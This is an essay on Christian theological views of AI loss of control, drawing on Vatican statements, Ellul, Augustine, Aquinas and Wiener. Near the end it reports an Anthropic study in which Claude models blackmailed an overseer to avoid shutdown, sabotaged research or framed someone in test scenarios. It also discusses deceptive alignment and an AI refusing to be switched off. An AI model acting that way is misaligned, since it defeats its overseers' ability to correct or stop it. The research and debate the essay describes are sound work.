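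A parapet, however, is cheap and prevents a well-known danger, while experts dispute the danger from superintelligence. The duty to protect one's neighbour does not settle how much society should give up to avoid a disputed danger, and it also applies to patients whom superintelligence might help cure. The argument needs an estimate of the risk, which has to come from outside theology.

Benanti's point about agency does not depend on such an estimate. He writes that people must resist the temptation "to abdicate our agency", which would be wrong even if the machine governed well. If scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe and most people wanted it, both of the Institute's conditions would be met. Within a few years, people might let it make nearly all their important decisions and no longer think of switching it off, though they still could. For Benanti, they would have abdicated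 their agency. His premise supports a permanent limit on what people may hand over, but the prohibition he endorses could end once its conditions were met.

The International Theological Commission, a panel of theologians that advises the Vatican, similarly warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could have consequences that "risk escaping human control" if people consciously weaken or abandon aspects of human intelligence. Its document, quoted in Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*, uses the term AGI for a future AI able to replace all the computational side of human intelligence.

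The demand for public consent also has a theological basis, though not one that would let a majority set aside its conscience. Kim observes that in the ancient Near East, the idea of a ruler as God's image legitimised the power of kings. Genesis extends that royal dignity to everyone, "slave and sovereign". If every person shares in it, a few companies lack the authority to decide for everyone else whether to create something that might rule them all.

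### The Vatican's warnings in September 2026

By September 2026, people inside the leading AI companies were publicly voicing these fears. The Catholic Herald reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger agreed with much of what Coxon wrote and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. These statements show that people close to the technology are sincerely afraid, but they are personal estimates.

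At a conference in the Italian parliament on 16 September, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State and most senior diplomat, asked those involved to "stop and genuinely reflect" on the consequences of AI. He was worried about countries that "want to go it alone", called for common rules that everyone helps to establish, and said that "the future of humanity is really at stake here". Abouna reported that in a message to an earlier conference on AI, he had asked whether human beings would "sooner or later bring about their own extinction" by introducing artificial forms of life.

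Leo spoke to journalists on his flight home from France on 28 September, the week after Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" at the United Nations. A reporter asked what the United States and China should do about catastrophic risks, meaning human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. Leo replied that the experts' concerns "should be taken seriously" and that he did not think they were "fake news", according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). He also said he was not in "panic mode" and could sleep at night.

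In the fuller version in Catholic News Service's *Pope Leo says he’s not in ‘panic mode’ over AI*, Leo wanted dialogue and study to ensure that AI never reaches a point "where it could destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation". The second outcome is closer to passive loss of control. He was "relatively optimistic" that this could work because enough people were seriously interested in the problem, but he warned against letting power, competition and the race toward AGI determine how AI develops.

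News reports differ on one of Pope Leo's remarks about AI regulation. In The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026), Leo notes that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia has announced possible guardrails for AI, then adds that "He's the same one, however," who says there should be no limits and no government regulation. Catholic News Service quotes him as saying "There is no one, however," who says this, which would mean nearly the opposite. The Straits Times version is more likely to be right, because ABC News also reports him saying that Nvidia had resisted outside regulation.

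Neither Leo nor Parolin asked for a prohibition in these remarks. Parolin's "stop" urged people to think about consequences, and the rules he wanted could take many forms. Leo had argued in *Magnifica Humanitas* for regulation and a slower pace, which is also less than the Statement on Superintelligence demands. A person can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still doubt that a ban would work, or think that supervised research is the best way to learn how to control AI. The headlines about Leo "contradicting Trump" are therefore evidence that he rejects the claim that the danger is invented, but not that he agrees with Benanti about what to do. Other Christians think that even the warnings are mistaken.

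The Vatican may have had its own reasons for stopping short. William Jones, a member of the Institute's staff, wrote in Compact before the encyclical appeared that the Vatican had so far placed little emphasis on catastrophic risk. He noted that superintelligence is a contested concept and that the Vatican would not want later developments to contradict what it said. The Vatican has been more definite about weapons, where it can name the decision that must stay with people. At a Vatican-hosted meeting on AI and nuclear weapons in July 2026, described in Religion Watch's *On/File*, Cardinal Baldassare Reina insisted that no machine belongs at the centre of decisions about humanity's survival.

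### Would a ban hand the lead to rivals?

The usual political objection is that a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the prevailing White House view as a belief that America will win the AI race by keeping regulation light. The article covered a letter in which more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked him to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Christians can also make the objection on moral grounds, because a government has a duty to protect its citizens from a hostile power armed with superintelligence.

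Two countries can each have a reason to race to build a superintelligence, even if both would be safer if neither did. Suppose each believes that whoever builds one has a one-in-five chance of losing control of it, with disaster for everyone. If one country is certain that the other will build it anyway, staying out does not remove the danger, and it leaves the rival with whatever benefits come if it keeps control. A common argument holds that nobody wins such a race because the first country to finish would be the first to lose control, but this overlooks the chance that the winner keeps control.

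The better reply is that the limit should apply to everyone. The group that drafted the September appeal asked for a binding treaty and an independent institution with the power to enforce it. LeggeZero compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, with inspectors visiting large AI laboratories, and argues that common limits would put companies and countries on an equal footing. However, Benanti himself told Reuters, in an interview carried by Cyprus Mail, that people can count and control nuclear weapons because they have to be kept in facilities, but "AI is not this visible."

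The United States and China showed small signs of cooperation in September 2026. At a meeting in Washington, Chinese President Xi Jinping told Trump that AI must remain "always under human control", and the two agreed to explore a way of notifying each other about AI incidents that affect national security, ABC News reported. Such a system would help the two countries manage an accident, but it would not limit what either of them builds.

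Jones offers human cloning as a precedent. The Catholic Church was among the institutions that condemned it early, and he credits Vatican documents, campaigns, national laws and non-binding international statements with creating a taboo that has largely held for twenty years. The example shows that people can decide to leave a technology alone without a world government forcing them to. But governments and investors expect military advantage and profit from superintelligence, whereas human cloning offered no military advantage and would have been profitable for few companies.

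How far the objection succeeds also depends on the Christian's theological premise. Someone who argues from the danger to their neighbours has to consider what a rival would do, and might reluctantly decide that their neighbours are safer if their own country builds first. A Christian who thinks it wrong in itself to create a master for humanity cannot reason this way, because Paul rejects doing evil so that good may come of it, and a rival's willingness to do the same evil would not change that. A person with this view would have to refuse even if the rival went ahead, and accept what followed. Moore and Rodriguez told Trump both that America must win and that some machines must not be built, but did not say what they would do if they had to choose.

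## The view that technology as a whole already escapes control

A ban on superintelligence makes sense only if people can still decide which technologies to have. Jacques Ellul, a French law professor and Protestant lay theologian, thought they had largely lost that ability by the middle of the twentieth century. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) wrote of the technical world then taking shape, "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided." Operators could control and switch off any of the machines he knew, but he thought nobody could stop or redirect the system as a whole.

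Ellul's life helps explain why he expected little from politics. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, he grew up poor in Bordeaux and discovered Karl Marx's writings and Christianity within a few years of each other. He lost his teaching post under France's wartime Vichy government and helped Jewish families reach safety. After the war he served on the city council for less than a year and concluded that politicians were powerless against the bureaucracy.

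### Ellul's argument

Ellul used "technique" to mean much more than machinery. His definition, as quoted in The New Atlantis, covers every method worked out by reason that has "absolute efficiency", in any activity. It includes propaganda campaigns and athletes' training programmes as well as power looms.

Ellul's argument begins with how such methods spread. Once measurement shows that one method is more efficient than another, anyone who prefers the less efficient one has to defend it, and tradition or pleasure will carry little weight as reasons. A dairy farmer may like milking by hand, but when her neighbours buy milking machines, the price of milk falls, and she must buy one too or give up the farm. She still decides, but the measurement has largely determined her choice. Ellul called this the automatism of technical choice.

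The new methods cause problems, and people turn to further methods to solve them. Ellul states the principle as "A technical problem demands a technical solution." Refrigeration is a good example, though not one he uses, because each sensible change of refrigerant left people needing another. Early household refrigerators often contained poisonous gases such as sulphur dioxide. Around 1930 chemists found a safe replacement in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), but these turned out to destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers then switched to gases that do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate, and they are now replacing those too.

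Some writers of Ellul's time noticed that people could not keep up with the technical world and proposed machines to make up for their shortcomings, including what people then called "thinking machines". Ellul replied that these machines would be more technique, one level up. The same reply applies to proposals to have AI systems supervise other AI systems that work too fast for people to follow. The supervision might succeed, but people would then depend on the supervisor. Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty in government, where a review of AI decisions may itself rely on "yet more AI-driven cognition".

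The last step concerns the purpose of all this activity. People originally wanted technology to bring comfort, hygiene and a higher standard of living. Ellul thought people lose sight of such purposes as the means multiply, and he pointed to the scientists at Los Alamos, who lived in a desert without ordinary comforts because their experiments were so dangerous. Experts who notice the missing purpose try to supply one, but they look for needs they can calculate and leave everything else "to the sphere of dreams". The New Atlantis illustrates this with standardised tests in American schools. Teachers and officials adopt tests to find out whether children are learning, then concentrate on raising the scores and stop asking what education is for.

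Ellul concluded that technique had become autonomous, a closed system with its own laws. At a 1962 conference on technology, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of this but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Ellul does often write as if technique had intentions, but his argument doesn't depend on it having any. Millions of people each have a good reason to use the more efficient method, and none of them can change the conditions that make it a good reason.

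The argument is most convincing where competition is fierce and success is easy to measure, as in farming or finance. Ellul insisted that it held everywhere, which led him to claim that jazz enslaves people and that progressive schooling is a hidden way of fitting children to society. The New Atlantis, though largely sympathetic to him, says such claims are "rotten sociology" if he meant them literally.

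### Guardini and the technocratic paradigm

Romano Guardini, a German Catholic theologian, reached a similar diagnosis in 1950 in *The End of the Modern World*, but he began with power. He thought modern people were wrong to assume that any increase in power was progress, because power can be used for almost any purpose and somebody has to decide how to use it and answer for the result. People, he argued, had gained power over nature much faster than they had gained the character to use it well. Large organisations made this worse because actions came out of departments and procedures, and it was hard to find anyone who would take responsibility for them. Guardini believed that demons, in the literal biblical sense, take charge of any power that no person's conscience governs.

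Guardini hoped that people might still acquire what he called "power over power" through humility and self-restraint. His account leaves more room for education than Ellul's, because if the trouble is that people have not yet learned to handle power, they might learn. Education would make little difference if, as Ellul argues, the more efficient method wins regardless of who is choosing.

*The Power of Humility in the Technocratic Age*, in The Distributist Review, calls Guardini's book "a crucial point of reference" for *Laudato si*, the 2015 encyclical on the environment. In the encyclical, Pope Francis (2015) borrows Guardini's claim that the deepest motive of technology is power, "a lordship over all", rather than profit or human well-being. He describes a technocratic paradigm, in which people treat the world as formless material to possess and reshape. For most of history, he writes,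 people intervened in nature but worked with what it offered. The new attitude has spread from science and engineering into economic and political life, so that efficiency, control and profit settle questions about how people should live. In *Laudate Deum* (2023), he summed up the paradigm as thinking "as if reality, goodness and truth automatically flow from technological and economic power".

Francis says that employing technology "as a mere instrument" has become inconceivable, because it is so hard to use without being ruled by its internal logic. He later called AI "above all else a tool". The two statements can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because a person can stop using a particular device much more easily than a society can stop relying on devices to solve its problems.

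Like Ellul, Francis warns that finding a technical remedy for each environmental problem may hide the deeper problem. But he also writes that technology shapes social life in ways that suit "certain powerful groups", and that people are free to limit and direct it. As evidence of this freedom, he mentions cooperatives of small producers who choose less polluting methods and a less consumerist way of life. These show that some people can live differently, but not that a whole economy could. He wants humanity to slow down, but denies that anyone is proposing "a return to the Stone Age".

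Catholic discussion of AI now draws on Guardini directly. Atienza (2026) reports in *What does Magnifica Humanitas say to Catholics today?* that Pope Leo XIV quotes him in the encyclical.

### Becoming like what one worships

In *From Fear to Theosis*, Machidon (2023) makes an Orthodox version of the argument, drawing on Ellul, the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, and much older sources. McLuhan, a Catholic, held that every technology both extends and numbs some human faculty. He thought the printing press had strengthened step-by-step reasoning at the expense of intuitive and even mystical thought. If AI extends human intelligence, Machidon reasons, people who rely on it can expect to lose some of their own. People and recommendation systems also influence each other, because the systems are trained on people's behaviour and then select what the same people watch, buy and read.

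Machidon sees here the very old principle in Psalm 115's warning about idols: "Those who make them become like them; so do all who trust in them." The idols have eyes but cannot see, so the psalm warns that people who trust them will lose their own sight. Jeremiah similarly says that Israel pursued worthless things and became worthless.

For Orthodox Christians the principle also has a hopeful side in theosis, a person's growth into the likeness of God by grace. Maximus the Confessor, a seventh-century Byzantine monk, taught that God takes form in people to the extent that they become like God through love and virtue. People will therefore come to resemble whatever they serve, and they are in danger if they serve something less than themselves. Machidon fears that people who worship AI would become "sub-human" while hoping to become more than human. Ellul's account of disappearing purposes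 suggests that this might happen because people who judge everything by what a machine can calculate stop caring about anything else.

In Maximus's reading, Adam lived without artifice before the Fall because he was free of disordered passions, loved God without distraction and did not have to reason his way from visible things to divine ones. But Maximus did not think technology was simply a mistake. Dumitru Stăniloae, a twentieth-century Romanian theologian, wrote in his notes on Maximus that three layers now stand between human beings and God: the fantasies that passions produce, the principles of technical skill, and the principles of nature. People should see through the fantasies and dismiss them, but they have to pass through the other two by learning them and using them well. Stăniloae held that technology must not develop "beyond the real needs of man", who must remain its master.

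Machidon concludes that fear of AI is a spiritual obstacle, just as worship of it is. His answer depends on people being able to recognise their real needs, an ability that Ellul thought technique was wearing away. A monk might still have this ability after decades of prayer, but millions of consumers and the companies that sell to them have no agreed way to identify real needs, and neither Machidon nor Stăniloae provides one.

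The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* warns in paragraphs 104 and 105 that AI can become an idol. Humanity is in some cases handing control of the world's resources to machines, according to the document, and some people are tempted to look to AI for meaning as their societies lose touch with God. It suggests that AI may be more seductive than the mute idols of the Psalms because it can speak, or at least appear to, and cites the Book of Revelation, where the image of a beast speaks and people must worship it. Because people made AI, trained it on human writing and keep it running with their labour, *Antiqua et Nova* argues that those who worship it are really worshipping humanity, which "becomes enslaved to its own work". McLuhan had made a similar point with the myth of Narcissus, who fell in love with his own reflection.

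This gives a rough way to tell idolatry from ordinary reliance. The departments are worried about people who treat AI as an "Other" greater than themselves, with which to share their existence and responsibilities. Someone who asks a chatbot to translate a letter from her brother is not doing that, but she comes close if she asks it whether to forgive him and follows its answer because she trusts it above her own conscience. Neither Machidon nor the departments offer evidence of how many people use AI this way, so their argument is a warning about where reliance can lead.

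### The secular argument about disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a loss of control without disobedient machines, in which firms and governments stop serving people once they no longer need people's work, spending and taxes. They extend the argument to force and culture. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces would make him less dependent on their consent. Harmful ideologies have been limited because they tend to die out with the people they ruin, but AI systems that created and spread ideas among themselves could remove that limit.

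The two accounts disagree about whether the loss has already happened. Ellul would see in a 1950s car factory workers whom managers had fitted to the machines. Kulveit and colleagues would notice that the factory could not run without those workers, who could therefore go on strike. Both descriptions are accurate. Replacing the workers with robots would free them from the assembly line but also take away their power to stop it. This could ease Ellul's problem while creating the one that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

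They also judge societies by different standards. Kulveit and colleagues call a society aligned when it gives people what they want, and they leave aside whether it is ethical or just. They acknowledge that culture shapes what people want, which makes the standard unstable. If AI gave everyone a charming companion and endless entertainment, and after a generation hardly anyone wanted children, friends or a say in public life, the society would still be doing well by this standard. *Antiqua et Nova* quotes the French novelist Georges Bernanos, who feared the growing number of people "accustomed from their childhood to desire only what machines can give". A Christian can say that these contented people have lost something, because Christianity holds that human desires have a proper object. Readers who reject that belief would need another reason to call it a loss.

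The secular argument is much easier to test. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions made by AI, and how much popular culture comes from people. If AI did most of the work for several decades while ordinary citizens kept their wealth and political influence, that would be strong evidence against the argument. Ellul offers no comparable test, and Francis's technocratic paradigm is an attitude, which is even harder to measure.

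The difference affects how each would judge a commonly proposed remedy, in which the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis objects to replacing workers because he regards work as part of the meaning of human life. For the same reason, he writes that financial help for the poor should always be "a provisional solution". An income that no government could cut would address much of Kulveit and colleagues' objection, but not Francis's.

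### Is the argument too deterministic?

Many critics have accused Ellul of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to follow. One early reviewer, quoted in The New Atlantis, added that nobody could prove Ellul wrong because his thesis was largely true by definition. If every efficient method counts as technique, an effective campaign against technique is also technique, so nothing could count as an escape from it.

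In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička makes a similar criticism of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they include the feedback that speeds up disempowerment but leave out the opposition it would provoke. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as opening a door that people then decide whether to walk through. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. These cases are good evidence that people resist when machines threaten their livelihoods, but weaker evidence that resistance works, since Jedlička notes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived.

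Other cases are harder for Ellul to explain. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in 1978 a narrow majority of voters refused to let it start, and it has never run. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out nearly all production of the CFCs that were destroying the ozone layer. These cases show that the strongest form of Ellul's thesis, that a technology's existence guarantees its use, is false.

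A weaker form of the view is still defensible. Austria built a coal-fired plant near the unused reactor, and refrigerator makers could use other gases. In both cases people gave up one method but kept what they had wanted from it, with little sacrifice. They would find it far harder to give up a technology that gave their rivals an advantage in nearly everything, as superintelligence might. Competition would then drive the technology forward, as Ellul thought the inner laws of technique did. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument, and future events could show it to be wrong.

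Ellul denied that he was a determinist. In the foreword to his book, he wrote that his forecast was probable but that events might disprove it, and that it would come true if people failed to assert themselves. He also wrote theological books as counterparts to his sociological ones, and regretted that hardly anybody read them together. In the theological books people are free, but their freedom comes from God, whom no human system contains. The New Atlantis summarizes his position as the view that faith is the only possible escape. This position answers the charge that he left individuals without hope, but it doesn't explain how Austrian voters could reject a power station without a shared faith.

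The Vatican departments resist determinism for a different reason, quoting the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". An executive who replaced her staff with AI could cite Ellul's sociology to claim that she had no choice. Under his theology she can't use that excuse, because if she was free to refuse, she is responsible for what she did.

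In later essays Ellul described this refusal as an ethic of nonpower, in which people agree not to do everything they can. Christians have a model in the Gospels, where Jesus declines to turn stones into bread although he is hungry. Ellul did not explain how a society would adopt the ethic, and he expected Christians who lived this way to suffer for it. Kulveit and colleagues give a secular reason to expect the same, predicting that those who resist the pressure to use AI will lose their place to those who don't.

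The Old Order Amish, a Protestant community in North America, come as close as anyone to practising it. They ask how a new device would affect their life together before they accept it, and many use a telephone in a shared booth rather than keep one at home. They give up income and convenience to do so. But they live in countries whose armies protect them and whose citizens buy their furniture, and a government that decided to do without advanced AI would have no such support.

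## The view that sin explains why creations disobey their makers

Ellul blamed the loss of control on efficient methods driving out all others. A much older Christian explanation is that things that ought to obey human beings no longer reliably do so because the first humans disobeyed God. This suggests that humans, having rebelled against God, should expect trouble from whatever they make, including AI.

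### Disobedience as a punishment

In *City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine defends God against the charge of having punished Adam too harshly. He argues that God's command was brief and easy to keep, which made breaking it worse. He also argues that the punishment matched the offence: "what but disobedience was the punishment of disobedience in that sin?" Because human beings refused to obey God, they can no longer make themselves obey their own will. Adam in Paradise could not do everything, but he could do whatever he wanted because he wanted only what he could do. His descendants want what they cannot have. Their minds are troubled against their will, and their bodies suffer, age and die.

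This condition is a loss of control over oneself, as when someone lies awake unable to stop worrying. The chapter does not discuss tools or machines, but one of Augustine's observations is relevant to AI. He notes that human disobedience did God no harm because God does not need human service, whereas people need the service of their bodies and suffer when it fails. A country that ran its hospitals and power grid with AI would depend on those systems much as a person depends on their lungs, so unlike God, it could be harmed by its creation's disobedience.

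In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas applied the idea to animals. In *Whether Adam in the state of innocence had mastership over the animals*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that God punished human disobedience with the disobedience of creatures that should be subject to humans. He concludes that before the Fall, nothing naturally subject to Adam disobeyed him. He gives three reasons why animals are naturally subject to humans. First, less perfect things in nature serve more perfect ones, as soil feeds plants and plants feed animals. Second, providence governs lower creatures through higher ones, and humans rank above animals because they bear God's image. Third, animals have only an instinctive prudence for particular acts, while humans have a general prudence that covers all practical matters.

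Some theologians believed that fierce animals were tame until Adam sinned. Aquinas calls this unreasonable, because human sin did not change the nature of animals. In his view, lions would have eaten meat in Paradise and still obeyed Adam. The Fall therefore damaged the relationship between people and animals, but only partly, since he notes that some domestic animals still obey. A sheepdog usually comes when its owner calls, after months of training. If AI resembles this case, the doctrine gives reason to expect incomplete control that takes constant work, but not a general revolt. A machine, like the lion, could become dangerous without becoming evil.

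The resemblance is doubtful, however. Aquinas thought animals were subject to people because God had ordered nature that way, whereas machines are subject to people only as far as people have built them well. His third reason, that general prudence ought to rule over narrow instinct, might also seem to favor rule by a machine that outperformed people at nearly every practical task. Aquinas could answer that prudence is a virtue, which requires wanting the right ends as well as planning well. That would show why people ought to be in charge of the machine, but it would not help them stop it.

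### Wiener's creator who can lose

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. In his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, he compared the inventor of a learning machine with God. He started from the Book of Job and John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which the Devil plays a kind of game against God for human souls. Jews and Christians traditionally regard the Devil as one of God's creatures. Wiener was puzzled that this creature, who is supposed to be subtle, would play against an opponent who knows everything and can do anything, since only a fool would do that. He concluded that the contest is real only if God is less than omnipotent and might lose.

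Orthodox Christians reject that conclusion, but they need not accept it to think about AI, since engineers are not omnipotent. Wiener asked more broadly whether any creator, "even a limited one", could play a meaningful game against his own creature. He found an answer in a checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM.

Wiener describes a learning program of this kind as scoring each legal move by combining several measures, such as how many pieces the program has, how freely they can move and how many squares they command. It makes the move with the highest score. After a number of games, it reviews the results and changes the weight it gives each measure, so that positions common in games it won score higher. The new weights make it in effect a different player, so tricks that used to beat it may stop working.

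After a day or so of learning, Samuel's program could beat him fairly consistently. He was no expert, and with a little more instruction he could win again. But Wiener argued that Samuel should have had no difficulty beating the program if he had foreseen all its new habits. This is a good reply to the comforting idea that a machine can do only what its makers expect. The program did not disobey Samuel, though, since he had built it to win and could have switched it off in the middle of a game.

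Later in the book Wiener describes a danger that is almost the opposite of disobedience. Adam and Eve understood a clear command and broke it, but a machine might follow a badly written command exactly. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father uses a magic charm to wish for £200, and the money arrives as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener expected learning machines to carry out instructions just as literally. If programmers told one to win a war game and left their own side's survival out of the definition of victory, it might win by exterminating everyone.

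Wiener advised keeping a way to intervene before the result is final. He would have hated to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle for taking over. He also warned that safety devices are of little use against a danger nobody has recognised.

In Wiener's account, people are the ones who sin. He describes a type of engineer or manager, the "gadget worshipper", who is impatient with human unpredictability and delighted to have a machine as a subordinate because it never talks back. Such a person may also want to escape blame for a dangerous decision by leaving it to a device that seems objective. Wiener compares using great powers for base purposes to sorcery and to simony, the buying and selling of church offices.

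Augustine ends his chapter with a list of disordered desires, and the last is the lust for ruling. Someone with that desire is in a poor position to judge whether a powerful machine is safe, because any warning would stand in the way of what he wants. This claim is more modest than the claim that machines will rebel, and it is easier to believe.

### Does the Fall tell engineers what to expect?

Augustine, Aquinas and Wiener do not themselves argue from the Fall to the behaviour of machines, but their ideas suggest an argument of this kind:

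1. God is a perfect maker, and some of the free creatures God made disobeyed.
2. Human makers are less wise, less powerful and less good than God.
3. Therefore, if human beings make machines that choose their own actions, they should expect at least as much disobedience.

If the Fall was a failure of craftsmanship, as the argument assumes, then the creations of less skilful makers will probably disobey more often. But in classical theology God made Adam good and gave him an easy command, and Augustine blames Adam, not his maker, for the Fall. If a lack of skill did not cause the disobedience, less skilful makers need not produce more of it. Someone could save the inference by saying that God tried to prevent the Fall and failed, but that would mean accepting a limited God like Wiener's.

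Christians often say that God permitted disobedience because creatures unable to refuse him their love could not give it freely. Engineers usually have no such purpose. A company that makes tax software wants correct returns, and would see no loss in a program that could not produce incorrect ones. The history of creatures whom God left free is therefore weak evidence about what a maker who wanted only reliability could achieve. Christian tradition also includes free creatures who never disobey, such as the angels who remained loyal. Many theologians hold that the saints in heaven are free and yet cannot sin.

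But developers want more than reliability. A pocket calculator is reliable partly because it has so little to decide. Developers want AI agents to do jobs that nobody has described in detail, so they have to let the agents choose how to do them, and the agents may choose badly. This carries some of the same risk as freedom in the theological sense, though it is not that kind of freedom. Developers accept the risk to make AI useful, whereas love was supposed to justify it in the case of human beings.

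A machine might also fail without choosing evil. In *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* (2025), Ted Peters quotes Noreen Herzfeld's warning that personifying AI is a category error because a computer has no will of its own. He also discusses Christopher Reilly's book *AI and Sin*, which is about how AI assists human sin and does not attribute sin to machines. If the Vatican and others are right to treat a disobedient machine as a faulty product, calling its failure a fall is only a metaphor.

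Peters is less certain. He distinguishes outer alignment, giving a system a reward that captures what people want, from inner alignment, ensuring that the trained system pursues what they want even in new circumstances. A system might instead deceive people to pursue other objectives. Peters thinks this "sounds like moral intelligence at work", and he asks whether forcing such a system to stay aligned could amount to enslaving it.

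His suggestion seems hasty. Deception takes planning and some ability to predict what other people will believe, but sin also requires knowing that the act is wrong. For example, a chess program can offer a piece as bait, but people don't blame it for doing so.

An earlier article, *Cybertheology and the Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Superintelligence* (Peters, 2024), discusses the "Frankenstein complex", the fear that creations will turn on their creators. Peters thinks the fear's long history in literature is a reason for caution. By itself, that history is better evidence of what frightens people than of what machines will do. But developers now train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, including stories about machines that turn on their creators.

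### Learning vice from human writing

A more concrete claim about sin is that AI picks up human vices from the text it learns from. *Hopes and Hazards of Artificial Intelligence* (Molhoek and Peters, 2024) gives the example of 600,000 emails from the energy company Enron, from which AI systems picked up employees' prejudices. It also cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that praised Hitler in 2016, probably because of what people had fed into it. Molhoek and Peters, both theologians, suggest that biased AI may bear out the warning in Exodus 20:5 that God punishes children for their parents' iniquity "to the third and the fourth generation".

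These examples are good evidence that AI can reproduce prejudice, but they have nothing to do with escaping control. The biblical comparison also needs care, because Ezekiel says that a son will not bear his father's guilt. A chatbot cannot bear guilt unless it is a moral agent. It can, however, inherit a pattern of behaviour, which may harm people who had no part in creating it.

Augustine spent years opposing the followers of Pelagius, a monk who taught that Adam harmed his descendants mainly by setting a bad example. Augustine held that the damage was much deeper, and that all people inherit it by descent. The Catholic Church later taught at the Council of Trent that original sin spreads "by propagation, not by imitation". An AI system that learns prejudice from emails has acquired it by imitation, so its condition is closer to Pelagius's idea of sin than to Augustine's. That gives some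 reason for hope, because better examples might correct the fault. Human writing contains plenty of them, including apologies, arguments about justice and accounts of people who made great sacrifices to do the right thing.

Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to disobedience in *Teaching Claude Why*. They investigated why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in invented test scenarios. In one scenario, the model discovers from emails that a man overseeing its shutdown is having an affair, and it can blackmail him to save itself. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Most of that training consisted of ordinary chats, so it gave the model little guidance on how to behave when it could use tools and act on its own.

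Kutasov and colleagues think that, without that guidance, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it in the usual way. They believe it probably learned from science fiction how AI characters behave. Two findings fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse on one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs improved its conduct. This is fairly good evidence that stories influence the behaviour, but it does not separate the effect of science fiction from that of the rest of the models' training data.

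It would be strange to blame the novelists, because nobody who wrote about a murderous computer in 1968 intended to train an AI system. The companies that gathered the stories, however, are responsible for finding out what their systems learn from them. Herzfeld has a useful term for harm of this kind, "cold evil", which Molhoek and Peters quote from her work on the environmental damage done by computing. She argues that much modern evil comes from what organisations do and, often, what they fail to do, and does not fit the medieval picture of individual sins.

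### Can training give a machine a good character?

If AI can learn vices from people, perhaps it can also learn virtues. The Christian Transhumanist Association, whose members want to use technology to extend human abilities, takes this view in *Super-Intelligence*. It calls for developers to build Christian archetypes into artificial general intelligence, such as the Good Shepherd, the Suffering Servant, the Wise King and the heart of Mary. It also wants the system to love its enemies, respect human rights and show compassion, gentleness and self-discipline. The association imagines that a powerful AI might conclude that it lives in a created world and that Jesus best represents the creator.

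The association does not explain how to build an archetype into an AI or how anyone would know that it had worked. Its archetypes could also conflict. In Isaiah, the Suffering Servant goes to his death like a lamb to the slaughter, which suggests that an AI modelled on him would let people switch it off. An AI modelled on a Wise King might refuse because its people still needed it. It could be sincerely benevolent by its own standards and still be what those who fear a loss of control want to prevent. There would also be a political dispute over who chooses the archetypes.

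For three years, scholars in the Virtuous AI project at the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences in Berkeley, California, studied whether AI could become virtuous and whether it could help people to do so. According to Molhoek and Peters, virtue takes personal resolve and habitual good behaviour over time, and no machine intelligence can acquire it that way. They say AI could give people useful information for moral decisions, but that this would not make anyone virtuous. In his 2025 article, Peters argues that AI cannot become virtuous because only a self can pursue virtue.

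Even if they are right, people might settle for less than virtue in the full sense. A guide dog lacks it but reliably stops at the kerb, even on streets where nobody has trained it. People need a powerful AI system to behave well just as dependably in unfamiliar situations. Researchers can test for that without deciding whether the machine has a self.

Kutasov and colleagues used three kinds of scenario, which gave a model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They then trained copies of it on different sets of examples, whose size they measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

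| Additional training | How often the model still misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of examples with reasons | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Training on examples of good conduct alone made surprisingly little difference, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Examples that included good reasons worked much better. The most encouraging result came from conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on this advice improved the model's own conduct, and the model also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on imitations of the test.

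The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

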